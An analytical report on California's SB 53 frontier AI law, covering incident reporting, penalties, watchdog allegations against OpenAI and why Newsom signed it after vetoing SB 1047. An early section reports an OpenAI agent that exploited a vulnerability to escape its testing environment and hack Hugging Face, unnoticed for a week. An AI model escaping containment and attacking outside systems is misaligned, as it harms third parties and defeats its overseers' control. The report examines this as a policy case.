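
Much of what SB 53 has produced since January 2026 is not public. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal where developers and members of the public can submit incident reports and developers can submit summaries of internal use, but it gives no figures for either. In August 2026, the state's register of agency reports showed no filing by Cal OES under *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* and gave 1 January 2027 as the first due date. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how many incident reports the agency has received. CalMatters had pointed out in December 2025 that the law stopped short of full public visibility.

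The best public test of the incident rules came in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent exploited a software vulnerability to escape its testing environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that the environment was isolated.

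This episode is close to what many people have in mind when they worry about loss of control, but Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply. The definition's clauses on model weights and loss of control could not apply because there was no known death or injury, and the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold. The deception clause comes closest, but exploiting a software flaw is not obviously a "deceptive technique" against the developer. OpenAI would also have had to conclude that the episode showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

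The July text might well have covered the incident. It made loss of control reportable if any property damage resulted, and the committee's amendments defined property to include intangible property. Breaking into a company's servers would probably have met that test. The September amendments may therefore have excluded the first prominent incident of the kind the law was meant to cover.

An earlier version would not have solved the problem of late discovery. The attorneys general cited a Reuters story in which sources said OpenAI had failed to notice the hacking for a week. SB 53's 15 days to report start at discovery, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time than a careful one.

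Wiener called the law's failure to cover the hack a mistake, according to Pho. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI similarly said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards". Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had previously opposed the law. New York and Illinois have enacted their own frontier AI laws with rules on incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

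The disclosure rules have given outsiders more information for judging whether developers comply. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Fortune (2026) reports the group's view that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

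The Midas Project made another allegation in September, after OpenAI released its Astra models. It said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one for loss of control, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project is an advocacy group, and no court has ruled on its allegations. But they support the Working Group's claim that public disclosure lets civil society help with oversight. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's conduct with its published commitments, whereas nobody outside the state government can check whether a company has filed its incident reports.

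However, only the Attorney General can sue. In February, the office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, and Fortune described an investigation only as a possibility. No lawsuit or penalty under SB 53 appears to be public.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for the companies subject to it. It is at most 0.2% of their yearly revenue, and 0.002% for a company with $50 billion in revenue. The July text allowed up to $10 million, but only for repeated, knowing violations that created a serious danger. It capped the penalty for an innocent paperwork error at $10,000 and gave first offenders 30 days to correct the mistake. The September amendments removed this grace period and replaced the separate limits with the single $1 million maximum, telling courts only to consider how severe the violation was.

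## Why did Newsom sign SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047?

The best-supported explanation is that SB 53 demanded far less of AI companies than SB 1047. The expert report also mattered because it gave Wiener and Newsom measures that both could defend. By 2025, federal inaction had strengthened the case for a state law. Newsom publicly credited the report but did not say how much the lighter duties influenced him, so any ranking of the causes is partly guesswork.

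### The explanation Newsom gave

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) called the California frontier AI report "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively" and wrote that the law built on it. This fits his veto message, in which he had asked for an empirical analysis first.

But Newsom's signing message does not mention SB 1047 or the veto, and it does not name any finding that changed his mind. Four of its six paragraphs discuss federal action or the lack of it, and only one discusses the report.

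Newsom had been noncommittal when the report came out in June 2025. In a statement from the California Governor's Office, he thanked the experts and accused President Trump of "dismantling laws protecting public safety", but he did not call for a bill.

Wiener gives the report a larger role. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the 16 July hearing, records him saying that he had waited for the report, found "very solid policy recommendations" in it, and added them to SB 53. In *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, an interview with Zeff (2025), he addressed Newsom directly: "The governor laid out a path, and we followed that path".

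The timing of the July amendments supports Wiener's account, but he gave that interview while the bill was on Newsom's desk, when he had a strong reason to praise the Governor's report. He had also told the July hearing that, given the veto, he needed to make sure the administration would support the bill.

The report's three leaders were more measured, saying in the California Governor's Office's signing announcement that the law "moves us towards" their principles of transparency and "trust but verify". Their measured wording was appropriate because the law had lost its requirement for independent audits.

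### What disappeared from the bill

The two bills shared an author and a subject, but they differed greatly in what they required:

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban; large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to carry out a full shutdown before training starts | No such duty |
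| Computing clusters | Operators must identify the largest customers and be able to cut them off | No duties |
| State oversight | Board of Frontier Models approves thresholds, audit rules and guidance | Department of Technology advises the legislature |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Harm caused by a model | Attorney General could seek damages | No new liability |
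| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047's maximum penalty would have risen with the cost of the computing used to train a model, while SB 53's is $1 million for a first or repeat offence. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, SB 1047 would have allowed up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat. If training cost $1 billion, those limits would have been $100 million and $300 million.

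The two bills penalise different conduct, though. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047's percentage-based penalties would have applied if a developer's model caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to publish or report required information, making false statements, or breaking its own framework, even if nobody is hurt. Five separate violations of SB 53 could cost a developer up to $5 million.

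San Francisco Public Press divided SB 53's maximum penalty by the 50 casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk and got $20,000 per life. This makes the law look stricter in one respect than it is, because SB 53 doesn't penalize causing a disaster. If a developer followed all the disclosure rules and its model killed 50 people, it would owe the state nothing under SB 53, and the victims would have to rely on ordinary law.

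Wiener stressed the change repeatedly. He told the July hearing that SB 53 was "a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill", and MultiState reports that he ended a social media post about the July amendments with "No liability." Newsom's veto message had not objected to liability, so Wiener was answering the companies' complaint as well as the Governor's.

By July, SB 53 had none of SB 1047's release ban, shutdown duty, cluster rules or Board. It was already much less demanding than SB 1047 before the September amendments cut it further. Those amendments also barred cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models, which spared companies from having to follow differing local laws.

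The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the provisions missing from SB 53 as some of SB 1047's most controversial. Critics had called the shutdown requirement, for example, technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. News coverage of the signing tended to stress SB 53's appeal to business, as in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

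### Supporters and opponents

Opposition was much weaker in 2025:

| Person or group | SB 1047 in 2024 | SB 53 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Praised parts of the bill but never formally supported it | Endorsed it in September |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Did not publicly oppose it, but asked Newsom to defer to federal standards |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it "a positive step" after the signing |
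| California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed, except for CalCompute |
| Members of Congress | Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and other California Democrats opposed it | Ted Lieu praised Newsom; Ted Cruz wanted to freeze state AI laws |

San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that registered opposition to SB 1047. In September 2025, the Assembly committee listed only nine opponents of SB 53, four of which said they would drop their opposition if legislators amended the bill. Some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the latest changes, but the difference is too large for that to explain much of it.

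Investors were still unconvinced. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz suggested that some California bills might violate the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that prevents states from unfairly restricting interstate trade. Wiener told Zeff that startups had been less engaged because SB 53 focused on the largest companies.

He was also not surprised that the large laboratories were no longer "at war" with him, since SB 1047 had been more of a liability bill. On this account, the laboratories softened their opposition mostly because SB 53 was a lighter bill, so their softer opposition should not count as a separate reason why Newsom signed it.

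Anthropic's endorsement supports that reading. In its letter to the Assembly committee, Anthropic contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year. It also described confidential summaries of internal-use assessments, which entered the bill on 5 September, so it was endorsing the bill as it stood after the main cuts. Dean Ball, who had supported the 2024 veto and later advised the White House on AI, called SB 53 a "victory for reasonable voices".

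The silence of other companies is harder to interpret. Assemblymember Diane Dixon asked Wiener at the 11 September hearing, also transcribed by CalMatters, why the large platforms had taken no position. He said he couldn't speak for them. Their trade associations were still objecting, and a company can avoid bad publicity by staying silent while its association objects.

Newsom gave the best evidence that lobbying mattered in 2024. Weeks before the veto, he told the Los Angeles Times that SB 1047 was a rare kind of bill, where the decision depended on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. He may have been joking, but the remark suggests that the lack of a trajectory analysis was not his only concern.

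A year later, Newsom was keen to show his independence from industry. In Bloomberg Government's *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI Sector* (2025), he says of an unnamed bill on his desk, almost certainly SB 53, "We worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry."

### Pressure from Washington

Newsom had written in his veto message that a California-only law might be warranted if Congress did not act. By September 2025, Congress had passed no AI safety law and had instead considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove the moratorium from a budget bill, but Senator Ted Cruz promised to revive it. MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) reported in September that a moratorium was again under consideration.

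California also risked losing some federal funding. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told federal agencies to limit some AI-related funding for states whose rules might make that funding less effective (Goodwin, 2025).

These threats could have pushed Newsom either way. A governor might avoid signing a law that could cost the state money and that Congress might soon override. Or he might sign quickly to give Congress a working state law to copy or at least bargain over. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Times of San Diego (2025) that SB 53 might become a "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for a first version with only the essential features.

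Newsom may also have had a personal motive. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) described him as a likely presidential contender in 2028 and suggested that the law could help distinguish him from Trump. This is plausible, since his office had presented the June report as a response to Trump, but it is a journalist's interpretation. It also doesn't explain why he would want this bill rather than a stricter one, which would have made the contrast sharper.

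### The federal-equivalence clause

SB 53 gives developers a way to avoid reporting the same incident under two sets of rules. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to deal with catastrophic risk and has incident-reporting standards equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then tell Cal OES that it will follow the federal rule instead, but breaking that rule also violates SB 53.

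Suppose Congress required developers to report critical safety incidents to a federal agency within ten days. Cal OES could accept that in place of California's 15-day deadline, as long as the federal definition of an incident was at least as broad. It could not accept a 60-day deadline, because that would be weaker than California's.

The clause covers only incident reporting, so large developers would still have to publish their frameworks and risk assessments under California law. OpenAI had wanted much more and, according to San Francisco Public Press, asked Newsom to treat any company that complied with federal or international frameworks as complying with the state's rules.

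Newsom singled out the clause in his signing message. He urged the legislature to align SB 53 with any future federal standards while keeping its "high bar", so he was willing to defer to a federal law that was at least as strong. No such law existed when he signed, so the clause didn't reduce anyone's work at first, but it gave him an easy answer to companies that complained about duplicate rules.

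### Telling the explanations apart

Much of the evidence fits every explanation. Newsom would have praised the report whether it had changed his mind or given him an excuse. His statement that SB 53 "strikes that balance" between safety and industry growth could refer to the report's advice, the bill's lighter duties or the less vocal opposition from lobbyists.

The changes between July and September are more informative. The July bill already contained the report's main recommendations, so if a lack of expert grounding had been the only obstacle, there would have been little reason to weaken it afterwards. But in late August, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that Wiener was still bargaining with technology companies that opposed the bill and trying to persuade the Governor to sign it.

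Adam Billen of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, told the September hearing that the final amendments came from negotiations with the Governor's administration and other interested parties, and that they brought the bill closer to the report. The new basic duties on smaller developers did so, because the Working Group had warned against exempting companies by size. But the amendments also removed audits, which moved the bill away from the group's recommendation of independent evaluation.

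This is good evidence that the weight of the duties mattered in its own right, but it doesn't show that Newsom would have vetoed the July version. It is also unclear who asked for each cut. Wiener's communications director told San Francisco Public Press that the Governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics had taken part in the discussions. When the newspaper asked who had made particular edits, Wiener's staff replied that they were "unable to answer these questions".

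Newsom's acceptance of a size threshold also suggests that his real concern was the burden on companies. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce reminded the July hearing that Newsom had objected to using size as a measure of risk, but the final bill still used training compute and he signed it. If that objection had been decisive in 2024, it should have troubled him again in 2025. A concern about burden fits his signature better, because a crude threshold matters less when the duties it triggers are light.

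One piece of evidence, however, suggests that the report made the final law stronger than it would otherwise have been. Daylami told the same hearing that the Chamber had taken no position on the spring version of SB 53. Its opposition came after Wiener added the report's recommendations. If Wiener and Newsom had only wanted a bill that business would tolerate, they could have kept the spring version.

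The federal explanation is the hardest to test. Federal inaction was a good reason to sign some AI safety law in 2025, but it was also a reason in 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The moratorium probably made him more eager to act without determining what he was willing to sign.

### Did the report provide cover or substance?

MultiState thought that the draft report's principles were surprisingly close to the final version of SB 1047, and that the report "perhaps gave the green light" to Wiener to try again. On this view, the experts mainly gave Newsom political cover. Because a respected group had now studied the issue, he could sign a safety bill without admitting that the veto had been a mistake.

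Fei-Fei Li's involvement gave Newsom especially good political cover. According to MultiState, she had lobbied against SB 1047, and Wiener reminded the July hearing that the group included one of that bill's most vocal opponents. An endorsement from a former critic helps a politician more than one from a longstanding ally. In Politico's *Newsom suggests he will sign major California AI bill* (2025), Newsom defends the unnamed bill by appealing to the experts' prestige, citing "Fei-Fei Li, the godmother of AI", along with Stanford, MIT and Berkeley, but he mentions none of their findings.

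The report mainly helped Wiener choose which parts of SB 1047 to bring back, since that bill already had published safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protections. But the report also affected the text of SB 53. The criteria for the yearly review clearly came from it, and Wiener's office said it had heavily influenced the July amendments, according to *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*.

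The report's advice does not account for what Wiener left out of SB 53. The Working Group took no position on liability for harm and did not advise against banning dangerous releases. Wiener more likely dropped those ideas because they had provoked so much opposition in SB 1047.

The report could therefore both provide political cover and influence the bill's content. It gave Wiener a reason to add disclosure rules to a modest whistleblower bill, and it gave Newsom a reason to accept them. Both could have dropped SB 1047's release ban without the experts' support.

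In 2026, neither Newsom nor the report's three leaders appear to have published a fuller account of the two decisions. The closest thing is his office's November announcement of the recommendations for state safety standards, which suggests that he had not objected in principle to telling developers what safety requires, but had wanted more evidence first. The politics had also changed by then, since OpenAI was asking for a stronger law. Newsom was also about to leave office, so his successor would have to get such standards past the industry.
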